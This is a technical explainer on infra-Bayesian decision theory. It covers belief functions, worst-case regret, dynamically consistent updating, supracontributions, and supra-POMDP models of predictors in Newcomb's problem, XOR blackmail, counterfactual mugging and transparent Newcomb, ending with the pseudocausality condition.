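Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.8 to "at most 25 red" and 0.2 to "any number of red balls". Betting on black then has a value of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent declines. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the value is 0.2875, so it bets.

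The agent averages over hypotheses but assumes the worst within each one. Kosoy justifies this by arguing that the prior is mainly a way to require low regret on every hypothesis, with looser requirements for more complex ones, which should take longer to learn.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting game to show how the worst-case rule can protect an agent from a predictor. The game has two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is "yes" with probability 1/2. The predictor, Omega, knows the answers and can foresee the agent's bets. Omega asks one of the questions, and the agent can either refuse to bet or bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong.

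Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet doesn't affect the right answer. For either question, he gives one of the two answers a probability of at least 1/2, so he expects a bet on it to earn at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05. But whenever there is a question Bob would get wrong, Omega asks it. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he earns an average of 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 a round.

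Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that allows for any way of choosing the question. Every way of betting has a worst case of −$0.475, and refusing is worth $0, so she refuses. She also refuses when Omega picks questions at random, and so misses out on a bet worth five cents. If her prior also includes the hypothesis that questions are random, she can recover most of that money by betting for as long as her running losses stay small.

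### Belief functions

The urn doesn't respond to the agent, but most environments do, so a hypothesis about an environment has to give a set of distributions for each policy. Let $\mu^\pi$ be the distribution over histories that results when policy $\pi$ meets environment $\mu$. A set of environments $E$ then determines a map

$$\Theta(\pi) = \text{the closed convex hull of } \{\mu^\pi : \mu\in E\}.$$

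For example, if an action leads to a particular observation with probability 1/12 in one environment and probability 1 in another, a policy that starts with this action gets a set in which the observation's probability ranges from 1/12 to 1. A map $\Theta$ from policies to such sets is called a *belief function*, or in later texts a *law*. The expected loss of $\pi$ is its maximum over $\Theta(\pi)$, and the agent looks for the policy that minimises it.

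Kosoy and Appel set out the theory in a series of posts from 2020, in which Appel writes as Diffractor. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that the theory treats belief functions rather than sets of environments as the basic objects because different sets of environments can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose an agent chooses action 0 or 1 and sees outcome 0 or 1. One environment always returns 0 and another always returns 1. Now add a third that returns whichever number the agent chose. In this environment, an agent that takes action 0 gets 0, as in the first, and one that takes action 1 gets 1, as in the second. Adding the third environment therefore doesn't change any policy's set of possible results or its worst case, and the belief function stays the same.

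A belief function need not come from ordinary environments. For any Newcombian problem $\nu$, the map $\Theta(\pi)=\{\nu^\pi\}$ is a belief function that assigns a single distribution to each policy, and the best policy under $\Theta$ is the optimal policy for $\nu$. But this only restates the problem, and it assumes the agent already has the right model.

Kosoy and Appel impose a continuity condition, under which changes to the policy in the distant future must have only a small effect on what happens now. A predictor that fills the box if the agent will one-box in the next 100 rounds meets the condition, but one that fills it only if the agent will one-box forever does not, because a single lapse in any round, however late, would leave the box empty today. The condition guarantees that a best policy exists.

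Policies in this theory don't randomise, so an agent that wants to act at random has to use a device in the environment, such as a coin. Its hypotheses can leave open whether the device is fair or whether a predictor can foresee the result. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of a man who meets Death in Damascus and has left his trusted coin at home.

### Regret and partial truth

The definitions of regret and learnability carry over once the worst case replaces the ordinary expectation. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a hypothesis $\Theta$ is

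$$R(\pi,\Theta,L) = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[L] - \min_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi')}[L],$$

the gap between the worst case for $\pi$ and the lowest worst case that any policy achieves. A class of hypotheses $\Theta_1, \Theta_2, \ldots$ is *learnable* if there is one family of policies $\pi_\gamma$ such that

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1} R(\pi_\gamma,\Theta_i,L^\gamma)=0 \quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $L^\gamma$ is the discounted loss.

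Kosoy and Appel proved that the classical result about priors also carries over. If a class is learnable, then for any prior that gives every member a positive weight, the optimal policies learn the class. A policy's expected loss under the prior is the sum of its worst-case losses on the individual hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities $\zeta_i$. Subtracting the best achievable loss on each hypothesis doesn't change which policy is optimal, so the optimal policy also minimises the weighted sum of regrets, $\sum_i\zeta_i R_i$. Since the class is learnable, some family of policies makes this sum tend to zero as $\gamma$ tends to 1, and the optimal policies must do at least as well. No regret $R_i$ can exceed the sum divided by $\zeta_i$, so each regret also tends to zero. A hypothesis with a weight of 1/100 can have a regret up to a hundred times the sum, so unlikely hypotheses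 may take long to learn.

So far this concerns regret on hypotheses, and the real environment is usually not a hypothesis of the agent's. But suppose the real environment $\mu$ satisfies one of them, in the sense that $\mu^\pi$ belongs to $\Theta(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$. The true expected loss cannot then be higher than the worst case, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^\pi}[L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[L] \;=\; \min_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi')}[L] + R(\pi,\Theta,L).$$

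As the regret vanishes, the agent does at least as well as it could have guaranteed if it had known from the start that $\Theta$ was true. It can do this without an exact model of $\mu$.

The guarantee may still fall well short of what the best policy for $\mu$ achieves. Suppose the agent has to guess each bit of a sequence, with a loss of 1 for every mistake, and its only true hypothesis is that every second bit is zero. In the worst case all its other guesses are wrong, so the guarantee is a mean loss of at most about 1/2. If the other bits are tosses of a fair coin, an agent that gets every second bit right has a mean loss of about 1/4. If they are all ones, an agent that knew this would lose nothing, but the guarantee is still only about 1/2. The guarantee improves only if the class contains a true hypothesis that covers more of the sequence. When several hypotheses are true, the bound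 holds for each, so the guarantee is the lowest of these bounds.

It is therefore unclear how much the theory helps in practice. A hypothesis that is too vague gives a useless bound, but one that gives a useful bound in a complicated world might have to be too detailed for any agent to handle. Newcomb-like problems are a favourable case, because "the predictor is right about me" is a short description of a part of the world that the agent could never model in full.

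### Updating without changing the plan

An agent could choose a whole policy at the outset and follow it without updating. It could instead update in the obvious way, by conditioning every distribution in the credal set on what it has observed. Kosoy said on AXRP that this leads to different behaviour from the original plan, because a good plan under the worst-case rule often hedges between branches, and conditioning discards the branches that didn't occur.

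Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the problem with two environments between which the agent has Knightian uncertainty. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In *Copy*, it has to name the side that came up. In *Reverse Heads*, it should say "tails" when the coin shows heads, and what it says when the coin shows tails makes no difference. Converted from rewards, the losses are:

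| Coin and answer | Copy | Reverse Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows heads, agent says "heads" | 0 | 1 |
| Coin shows heads, agent says "tails" | 1 | 0 |
| Coin shows tails, agent says "heads" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coin shows tails, agent says "tails" | 0 | 0.5 |

Judged before the toss, the best policy is to say "tails" every time. Its expected loss is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.5. An agent that names the side it sees has an expected loss of 0 in Copy but 0.75 in Reverse Heads.

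If the coin shows heads and the agent conditions each environment separately, "heads" has a loss of 0 in one and 1 in the other, and so does "tails". The worst cases are equal, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If saying "heads" in Reverse Heads has a loss of 0.9 instead of 1, the agent has a reason to break its plan. After seeing heads, it prefers "heads", with a worst case of 0.9 against 1 for "tails". Before the toss, always saying "tails" is still better, with a worst case of 0.5 against 0.7 for naming the side it sees.

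The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping track of what was at stake in the branch that didn't occur. It works with pairs $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda\ge0$ a scale factor and $b$ an *offset*. The expected loss for a pair is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[L]+b.$$

At the start, $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$. When the agent observes something, it keeps only the part of each pair's measure that agrees with the observation, without rescaling it to a total of 1. It adds the expected loss from all the other branches to the offset.

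In the example, the agent would have said "tails" if the coin had shown tails. That branch had probability 1/2, so it contributes 0.5 × 0 = 0 to the expected loss in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. These contributions are the two offsets, and both environments keep a measure of 0.5 on heads.

| Answer on seeing heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
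| "tails" | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it had planned. The scale factor matters when the environments assign different probabilities to the observation. If heads had probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in the other, their total measures after the update would be 0.9 and 0.1, whereas conditioning would make both equal to 1.

A final step rescales the result. Let $c$ be the worst-case total if the loss after the observation were 0, and $c+p$ the worst-case total if it were 1. Here $c=0.25$ and $c+p=0.75$, so $p=0.5$. The update subtracts $c$ from every offset and divides both parts of every pair by $p$. For any way of continuing after the observation,

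$$\text{worst case of the whole policy} = c + p\times\text{worst case after the update}.$$

The updated worst cases are 0.5 for "tails" and 1 for "heads", and the formula returns the original 0.5 and 0.75. Since $p$ is positive, one continuation ranks higher than another after the update exactly when the whole policy containing it ranked higher before. This property is called *dynamic consistency*, and Kosoy and Appel proved it for belief functions in general. An agent that updates this way has no reason to depart from the policy it would have chosen at the start, which is what updateless choice requires.

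The number $p$ replaces the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule. When the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, the update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its own $p$. If the agent's actions no longer matter under a hypothesis, its $p$ is 0, so its weight becomes 0. When each hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

The offsets depend on what the agent would have done in the other branch, so the agent has to know this before it can update. Suppose it would have mistakenly said "heads" when the coin showed tails. The offsets are then 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. On seeing heads, the worst case is now 0.75 for saying "heads" and 1 for saying "tails", so the agent should say "heads". The right action in one branch can therefore depend on what the agent would have done in a branch that never happened. Real agents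 rarely know their whole policy, and Kosoy and Appel present the requirement to know it as part of an ideal standard.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993. Kosoy considers the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism to be its combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, and thinks good learning algorithms matter more in practice than the update rule. The rule lends itself to computation. Aryal and colleagues, who built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, store only the corner points of each set of pairs. A finite list is enough because the update is linear before rescaling and so creates no new corners. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners.

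### Contributions

Newer versions of the theory use a simpler object than the pair. A *contribution* on a finite set $X$ is a function $\theta: X\to[0,1]$ whose values add up to at most 1. It is a probability distribution from which some of the mass may be missing, and the missing part represents the probability of a logical contradiction. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[L]=\sum_{x\in X}\theta(x)L(x),$$

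so missing mass adds nothing to the loss. A contradiction therefore counts as the best possible outcome for the agent.

A hypothesis now uses sets of contributions in place of credal sets. Such a set $\Theta$ is a *supracontribution* if it is closed and convex, contains the zero function, and contains every contribution that is nowhere larger than one of its members. Its expected loss is again the maximum,

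$$\mathbb{E}_\Theta[L]=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathbb{E}_\theta[L].$$

Adding every contribution that lies below a member of a credal set turns the set into a supracontribution. The worst-case expected loss stays the same, because a smaller contribution never has a higher expected loss than the member it lies below.

Supracontributions can also express partial membership. A distribution $P$ belongs to $\Theta$ to degree $q$ if $q$ is the largest number for which the scaled-down distribution $qP$ is in $\Theta$. In the urn example, suppose that declining the bet has a loss of 0.3, "exactly 25 red" belongs fully, and "all red" belongs to degree 0.2. Betting on black has an expected loss of 0.25 under the first and a scaled loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 under the second, so the worst case is 0.25 and the agent bets. If "all red" belongs to degree 0.5, the worst case rises to 0.5 and the agent declines.

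At the extreme, a set may contain only the zero function. The expected loss is then 0 for every loss function, and the set represents an outright contradiction. A hypothesis can assign this set to an event that it rules out, such as the agent acting differently from what a perfect predictor foresaw.

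## How a predictor is written into a hypothesis

The belief function $\Theta(\pi)=\{\nu^\pi\}$ describes a perfect predictor exactly, but it takes the agent's whole policy as input. Most learning algorithms need a model that takes one action at a time and returns what happens next. Kosoy and Appel found a way to write a predictor into such a model, so that the environment responds only to actions but the agent still plans as if the environment responded to the policy.

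### Hard-coding the prediction

Start with an environment in which the next observation depends on the history, the latest action and the agent's policy. The construction that Kosoy and Appel published in 2020 has three steps:

1. Put a fixed policy in the place of the agent's policy, as the prediction. Doing this for every possible policy gives a family of ordinary environments, each with one definite prediction built in.
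2. Leave it wholly uncertain which member of the family is the real environment. The agent has no probabilities for the predictions, only the list of them.
3. Add a rule to each environment: if the agent ever acts against the built-in prediction, it goes to *Nirvana*, an imaginary outcome of the best possible value.

In Newcomb's problem the family has two members. In one, the predictor expected one-boxing and filled the opaque box, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing leads to Nirvana. In the other, the predictor expected two-boxing and left the box empty, so two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing leads to Nirvana. The worst-case payoff is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so a worst-case planner takes one box.

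Without the third step, the agent would take both boxes, because one-boxing could leave it with nothing while two-boxing guarantees at least $1,000. Nirvana changes the answer because an adversary trying to hurt the agent has to avoid it, and can only do so by predicting correctly. The agent's hypothesis still allows wrong predictions, but a wrong prediction that the agent's action will expose never determines the worst case.

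The value of Nirvana has to match the planning rule. An agent that plans for the best case would need the opposite value, a terrible outcome for acting against the prediction. A worst-case planner with that value would expect the predictor to be wrong under every policy, so all policies would look equally bad.

### From Nirvana to a contradiction

In the 2020 version, Nirvana has infinite reward, or a loss of minus infinity. Any chance of exposing an error is then enough to keep the error out of the worst case. But infinite values fit badly with losses between 0 and 1, and Kosoy and Appel needed several special conditions to accommodate them. Infinite reward also rules out private randomness. An agent that tossed a coin nobody else could see would contradict every definite prediction with some probability, so it would expect an infinite reward whatever else it did.

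The alternative is to give Nirvana a loss of 0 from then on. Kosoy and Appel already found this mathematically cleaner in 2020. It covers fewer problems, though, because a tiny chance of a finite reward may not make up for the harm from a wrong prediction.

Later versions of the theory have no Nirvana state. Instead, the process stops in a contradiction when the agent acts against the prediction. The only possible continuation is the zero contribution, so the probability of that branch is dropped and adds nothing to the loss. Appel proved in 2021 that, for models of this kind, replacing the contradiction with an explicit Nirvana state, valued as the best outcome, does not change any policy's expected loss.

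### The model built from a Newcombian problem

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model of an agent that cannot see the whole state of its environment. The current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent sees only an observation determined by the state. In a *supra-POMDP*, each state and action lead to a supracontribution over next states instead of a single distribution, so the model can leave some transition probabilities unspecified, and the probabilities can sum to less than one. A supracontribution also describes the agent's uncertainty about the first state. A *copolicy* picks one of the allowed contributions at the start and at every later step, and its choice can depend on all the states and actions so far. The agent plans for the worst copolicy.

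Any Newcombian problem $\nu$ gives rise to a supra-POMDP, here called $M_\nu$. Its states are pairs $(\rho,u)$, where $\rho$ is the policy that the predictor expects and $u$ is the string of observations so far in the episode. At the start $u$ is empty and $\rho$ may be any policy. The agent sees the latest observation in $u$ but never sees $\rho$. After an action $a$, the transition follows one of three rules:

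$$
T\big((\rho,u),a\big)=
\begin{cases}
\text{keep } \rho \text{ and draw the next observation from } \nu(\rho,u) & \text{if } a=\rho(u),\\[2pt]
\{0\} & \text{if } a\neq\rho(u),\\[2pt]
\text{start again with } u \text{ empty and } \rho \text{ open} & \text{if the episode is over.}
\end{cases}
$$

The first case leaves out the smaller contributions that every supracontribution contains. In the third case, the next episode begins with a new prediction, and the agent is again completely uncertain about it.

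The agent's own policy $\pi$ appears nowhere in these rules. It affects the result only by deciding which episodes survive. Over a single episode, the expected loss of $\pi$ in this model is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{M_\nu^{\pi}}[L]=\max_{\rho}\;\sum_{h\ \text{consistent with}\ \pi}\nu^{\rho}(h)\,L(h),
$$

where the sum runs over the complete episodes $h$ in which every action is the one $\pi$ would take. If the prediction is correct, $\rho=\pi$, no probability goes missing and the sum is the true expected loss of $\pi$ in the problem $\nu$. The maximum cannot be lower than that, so the model never makes a policy look better than it is. It can make a policy look worse, if some wrong prediction would still do more harm than the correct one after the episodes that expose it have dropped out. That happens in one of the transparent versions of Newcomb's problem, but not in the three problems that follow.

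### Newcomb's problem

If $1,000,000 has a loss of 0 and $1,000 has a loss of 1, a correct prediction gives a one-boxer a loss of 0. A wrong prediction leads to a contradiction as soon as the agent acts, which also contributes 0, so the one-boxer's worst-case loss is 0. For a two-boxer, a correct prediction gives a loss of 1 and a wrong one again contributes 0, so the worst-case loss is 1.

One-boxing is therefore optimal in the model, as in the original problem, and the losses are the same in both. The same calculation holds in every episode, so a learner that has $M_\nu$ among its hypotheses must one-box in nearly every episode to keep its regret on that hypothesis low.

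### XOR blackmail

A wrong prediction is always revealed in Newcomb's problem but only sometimes in XOR blackmail, so in XOR blackmail the missing probability has to be weighed against the probability that remains.

A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner would pay if sent a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if there are no termites and the owner would pay, or there are termites and the owner would not pay. This rule is an "exclusive or" (XOR), because it requires exactly one of "there are termites" and "the owner would pay" to be true. The letter includes this explanation.

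Evidential decision theory recommends paying. After receiving the letter, an owner who pays can infer that the house is sound and loses $1,000, while one who refuses can infer that it has termites. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because the payment has no effect on termites.

The two policies do differ in how often the letter comes. An owner disposed to pay gets it whenever the house is sound, which is 99% of the time, and pays on each occasion. An owner disposed to refuse gets it only when there are termites. The infestation is equally likely for both. With a loss of 0 for losing nothing, 0.001 for losing $1,000 and 1 for losing $1,000,000, the true expected losses are

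$$
\text{pay: } 0.99\times0.001+0.01\times1=0.01099,\qquad
\text{refuse: } 0.99\times0+0.01\times1=0.01.
$$

In money, the policy of paying costs $990 more per episode on average. In the supra-POMDP, each policy also has to face the wrong prediction:

| Owner's policy | Blackmailer expects payment | Blackmailer expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

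If the blackmailer predicts a refusal but the owner's policy is to pay, the expected loss is 0. In 99% of cases the house is sound, no letter comes and the loss is 0. In the other 1% there are termites and a letter comes. The owner then pays, which contradicts the prediction, so the hypothesis drops this 0.01 of probability and it adds nothing to the expected loss.

If the blackmailer expects payment but the owner would refuse, a letter arrives 99% of the time. Each refusal contradicts the prediction, which removes 0.99 of the probability. The remaining 1% of cases, with termites and no letter, contribute an expected loss of 0.01, the same as under a correct prediction. An adversary therefore gains nothing by predicting wrongly, and refusing remains the better policy, with an expected loss of 0.01 against 0.01099 for paying.

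### Counterfactual mugging

In this version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor still asks for $100 on heads, but the prize on tails for an agent that would have paid is $10,000. Scaling the outcomes evenly gives a loss of 0 for winning $10,000, a loss of 1 for losing $100, and a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990, for getting nothing. The model then gives these expected losses:

| Agent's policy | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
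|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse on heads | 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

The entries with a bare 0 for heads are the contradictions. The agent's best policy is to pay, and the worst case for each policy is again its true expected loss. For the paying agent the margin is thin, since its loss would be 0.5 with a correct predictor and 0.495 with one that wrongly expected it to refuse. The correct prediction gives the larger loss on any scale, because losing $100 on heads is worse for the payer than getting nothing on tails, which is all it loses under a wrong prediction.

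This determines what the agent would choose before the toss. The choice is harder after the coin lands heads, when the agent can no longer win the $10,000. The offset in the infra-Bayesian update matters at this point. The tails branch contributes 0.5 × 0 = 0 if the predictor expected payment and 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 if it expected refusal. Heads keeps a measure of 0.5 in both cases.

| On seeing heads | Predictor expected payment | Predictor expected refusal | Worst case |
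|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.495 + 0 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.495 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

The agent pays.

An agent that simply conditioned on heads would have dropped the offsets. Its worst-case loss would be 1 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so it would refuse, even with the rule about contradictions in place. The construction therefore makes the agent account for the prediction, but the agent keeps to its plan after seeing the coin only because of the update rule.

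### Is the device artificial?

Chris Leong objected that this treatment of Newcomb's problem adds Nirvana by hand. The modeller gives the inconsistent cases an infinite value so that the worst-case rule ignores them, but could just as well have excluded them at the start. On this view, the theory contributes nothing to the solution, and Nirvana only makes an assumption look like a discovery. Leong added that he would think differently if the infinite value arose by itself.

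A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* made a related objection, that the procedure looks like evidential decision theory with zero credence in wrong predictions. Another participant agreed that the two coincide in Newcomb's problem, but pointed out that they differ in counterfactual mugging, where the infra-Bayesian agent pays after seeing the coin. They also differ in XOR blackmail, where an evidential agent that is certain of the blackmailer's accuracy pays and the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

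That doesn't answer Leong, who could rule out every combination of a policy with a wrong prediction and then compare whole policies. In all three problems, this gives exactly the same losses as the supra-POMDP. He is right that the device adds nothing to finding the right answer when the problem's rules are already known.

Crossing out, however, removes a wrong prediction altogether, whereas the three-case rule removes only the episodes in which an action exposes the error. Other effects of the wrong prediction remain, such as the 0.01 that a refusing owner loses to a blackmailer who expected payment. In XOR blackmail the remaining effects are harmless. Where they are harmful, the rule gives a worse answer than crossing out would, and Leong cited its failure in transparent Newcomb as evidence for his view. But a rule that merely returned the modeller's assumption would not fail there. The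 three-case rule assumes only that actions which prove the predictor wrong don't count against the agent, which is weaker than assuming that the predictor is right.

Kosoy gave two replies. The first was that nobody has to posit Nirvana, because the transition can vanish when the agent acts against the prediction. This removes the infinite reward and the imaginary state. It is a weaker answer to the charge of artificiality, since the modeller still has to write the second of the three transition rules, and the convention that missing probability adds no loss has the same effect as Nirvana.

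She also replied that the objection is about the wrong part of the contribution. She thinks the interesting test is what a learner converges to. An infra-Bayesian learner provably converges to the optimal reward in Newcomb-like games where ordinary reinforcement learners fail, provided the games satisfy the pseudocausality condition.

In counterfactual mugging, a learner that estimates the value of each action after heads learns to refuse, and so earns nothing on tails either. An agent whose policy is to pay earns an average of $4,950 per episode. An infra-Bayesian learner learns to pay if the right supra-POMDP is among its hypotheses.

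For such a learner, the construction supplies a form that hypotheses can take, but it doesn't settle whether one-boxing is optimal. For example, a contrary predictor could fill the opaque box if and only if it expects two-boxing. One-boxers would then get nothing and two-boxers would get $1,001,000, so the same three transition rules would make two-boxing optimal. An agent can hold both models as hypotheses and learn from the money it receives which is true.

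This reply answers most of the objection, but it changes the question from what solves Newcomb's problem to what a learner needs in order to solve it. The modeller also has to give the learner a class of hypotheses that includes models in which contradictions incur no loss, and a sceptic can still ask why a learner should have such models.

### Updating on one's own action

A result Appel published in 2021 bears on the sceptic's question. He began with hypotheses that are sets of distributions over complete histories, in which the agent's actions are events like any others rather than choices. The natural way to find out what would happen if the agent took a certain action is to update such a hypothesis on the event that the agent takes it.

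An infra-Bayesian update needs a value for the histories it discards. When the agent updates on an observation, it uses its real losses in the other branches, which is why it keeps its promise to the mugger. But when it considers an action, what would have happened under a different action no longer matters. A neutral constant therefore seems right, and the two obvious candidates are 1, the worst loss, and 0, the best.

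Appel compared them on a small example. Two distributions give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Let the loss after the event be $\ell$ under both. If discarded histories count as a loss of 1, the totals are

$$
0.8+0.2\,\ell\quad\text{and}\quad 0.2+0.8\,\ell .
$$

The first total is larger for every $\ell$ below 1, so the distribution that gave the event low probability determines the worst case. An update should do the reverse. If discarded histories count as a loss of 0 instead, the totals are $0.2\,\ell$ and $0.8\,\ell$, and the distribution that gave the event high probability has more weight.

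So the sensible update treats everything incompatible with the agent's action as the best possible outcome. Appel proved that this is equivalent to leaving compatible histories unchanged and sending all others to a contradiction. When he used this update to turn a hypothesis about whole histories into a step-by-step model, the Nirvana rule appeared in the transitions without his adding it. He noted a similar feature in an older proposal, modal decision theory, where an agent that finds a proof that it won't take some action takes that action.

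The rule has a side effect, which Appel examined through the *cosmic ray problem*, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. An agent can go left, with a loss of 0.6, or right, with a loss of 0.5. A cosmic ray may strike its circuits, reverse its choice and corrupt its later decisions, for a loss of 1. The agent is nearly certain that it will go left, so going right would be strong evidence of a cosmic ray. An evidential agent therefore goes left, which confirms its expectation. The infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends on how the hypothesis describes the situation:

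| Hypothesis | Loss from going left | Loss from going right |
|---|---|---|
| Left with probability 0.999, otherwise right because of a ray | 0.5994 | 0.001 |
| Either path possible, but going right always comes with a ray | 0.6 | 1 |
| Either intention possible, and a ray reverses it with probability 0.001 | 0.5994 | 0.4995 |

Under the first hypothesis, the agent goes right because nearly all the probability is on outcomes that contradict that action, and these count as a loss of 0. This is a bad reason, since the agent would go right even if the path led over a cliff. Under the other two hypotheses, it acts as it should. It goes left if the right-hand path really brings the ray, and right if rays are rare whatever it intends.

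Appel concluded that a hypothesis should leave the agent's choice completely uncertain rather than assign it a single probability. The second step of the original construction does this. If at least one distribution in the set predicts the action, the agent takes into account the consequences predicted by that distribution instead of collecting a reward for being unpredictable.

This comes close to what Leong asked for, because the value of a contradiction now follows from a general requirement on updating and was not chosen to make agents one-box. The derivation still assumes the worst-case rule and requires a choice between two constants, one of which gives absurd results. It explains why the agent should incur no loss when its action refutes a prediction, but it does not protect the agent from a false prediction that none of its actions will ever refute.

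## The pseudocausality condition

In full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb, a predictor that wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the million leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can never refute the prediction. The supra-POMDP $M_\nu$, which hard-codes every possible prediction and drops the episodes that refute one, gives the wrong answer here. The pseudocausality condition is an attempt to specify exactly which problems avoid this failure.

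### A prediction that no action refutes

Let $1,000,000 have a loss of 0, $1,000 a loss of 0.999 and nothing a loss of 1. The model $M_\nu$ then gives the following losses for a single episode. The two predictions that make the predictor fill the box share a column because their losses are the same.

| Agent's policy | Expected: one box if full | Expected: one if empty, both if full | Expected: always both | Worst case | True loss |
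|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One if empty, both if full | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both if empty, one if full | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Always both boxes | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

An agent that always takes one box gets a million dollars every time against a perfect predictor. But if the predictor expects it to take one box when the box is empty and both when it is full, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent takes it and gets nothing. The predictor expected the agent to do this on seeing an empty box, so there is no contradiction, and the loss of 1 stays in the model.

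This policy therefore ranks last in the model, although no policy does better in the real problem. Two policies tie for first, each with a loss of 0.999. In the real problem, one earns $1,000,000 and the other $1,000, and a learner with low regret on $M_\nu$ may settle on either. The learner plans for an empty box regardless of what it would do with a full one. An infinite reward for refuting the predictor wouldn't help, because the agent has no chance of collecting it.

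A small change to the rules turns this indifference into a mistake. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if the agent would take one box whatever it saw. Always taking one box is then the only policy that earns a million. In the model, its worst-case loss is still 1, because the predictor may expect the policy "one if empty, both if full" and leave the box empty. The two policies that take both boxes on seeing an empty one still have a worst-case loss of 0.999, and they actually earn $1,000. A learner that minimises its regret on this model will therefore give up $999,000 in nearly every episode.

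### Three definitions

All the definitions compare what happens under one policy with what another policy would have done. The set $C_\pi$ consists of the complete histories in which every action is the one $\pi$ would take, whatever the observations. The *support* of a distribution $\mu$, written $\operatorname{supp}\mu$, is the set of histories that $\mu$ gives positive probability.

Kosoy and Appel's original version, from 2020, is called Condition P. For a belief function $\Theta$ that assigns a set of probability distributions to each policy, it requires that for all policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

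$$\mu\in\Theta(\pi)\ \text{ and }\ \operatorname{supp}\mu\subseteq C_{\pi'}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu\in\Theta(\pi').$$

Suppose $\mu$ is a possible result of following $\pi$, and $\pi'$ would have taken the same actions in every history that $\mu$ allows. The two policies then differ only in situations that have probability zero under $\mu$. Condition P requires $\mu$ to be a possible result of $\pi'$ as well. In a Newcombian problem, each policy leads to a single distribution, so the condition requires that $\nu^\pi=\nu^{\pi'}$ whenever $\operatorname{supp}\nu^\pi\subseteq C_{\pi'}$.

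Full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb violates pseudocausality. An agent that always takes both boxes sees an empty box and gets $1,000. A second agent, which takes both boxes if the box is empty and one if it is full, would act the same way if it saw an empty box, but it sees a full box and gets $1 million. Repairing the violation requires adding the empty box to the second agent's possible outcomes. The supra-POMDP does this, which raises that agent's worst-case loss from 0 to 0.999.

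Appel restated the condition in 2021 as an inequality. Imagine that the agent follows $\pi'$ while the rest of the world proceeds as if it followed $\pi$. Histories in which $\pi'$ would act differently end in a contradiction. The inequality says that such a misprediction never leaves the agent worse off than a correct prediction would. If a contradiction counts as a loss of 0, it reads

$$\max_{\mu\in\Theta(\pi)}\ \sum_{h\in C_{\pi'}}\mu(h)L(h)\ \le\ \max_{\mu\in\Theta(\pi')}\ \sum_{h}\mu(h)L(h)$$

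for all policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and every loss function $L$ with values between 0 and 1. This can be called the *value-1 form*, since a loss of 0 corresponds to a utility of 1.

In the *infinite-value form*, a contradiction has a loss of minus infinity. The maximum on the left therefore ignores any distribution in $\Theta(\pi)$ that gives a contradiction positive probability, leaving only those with support inside $C_{\pi'}$. For every loss function, none of these may have a higher expected loss than the worst case in $\Theta(\pi')$. Because $\Theta(\pi')$ is closed and convex, this holds only if they all belong to $\Theta(\pi')$. For sets of probability distributions, the infinite-value form is therefore equivalent to Condition P.

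Brittany Gelb gave a weaker definition in 2025, in a series of introductions to the theory. It applies to a Newcombian problem together with its loss function. The problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\operatorname{supp}\nu^{\pi}\subseteq C_{\pi^*}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi\ \text{is also optimal}.$$

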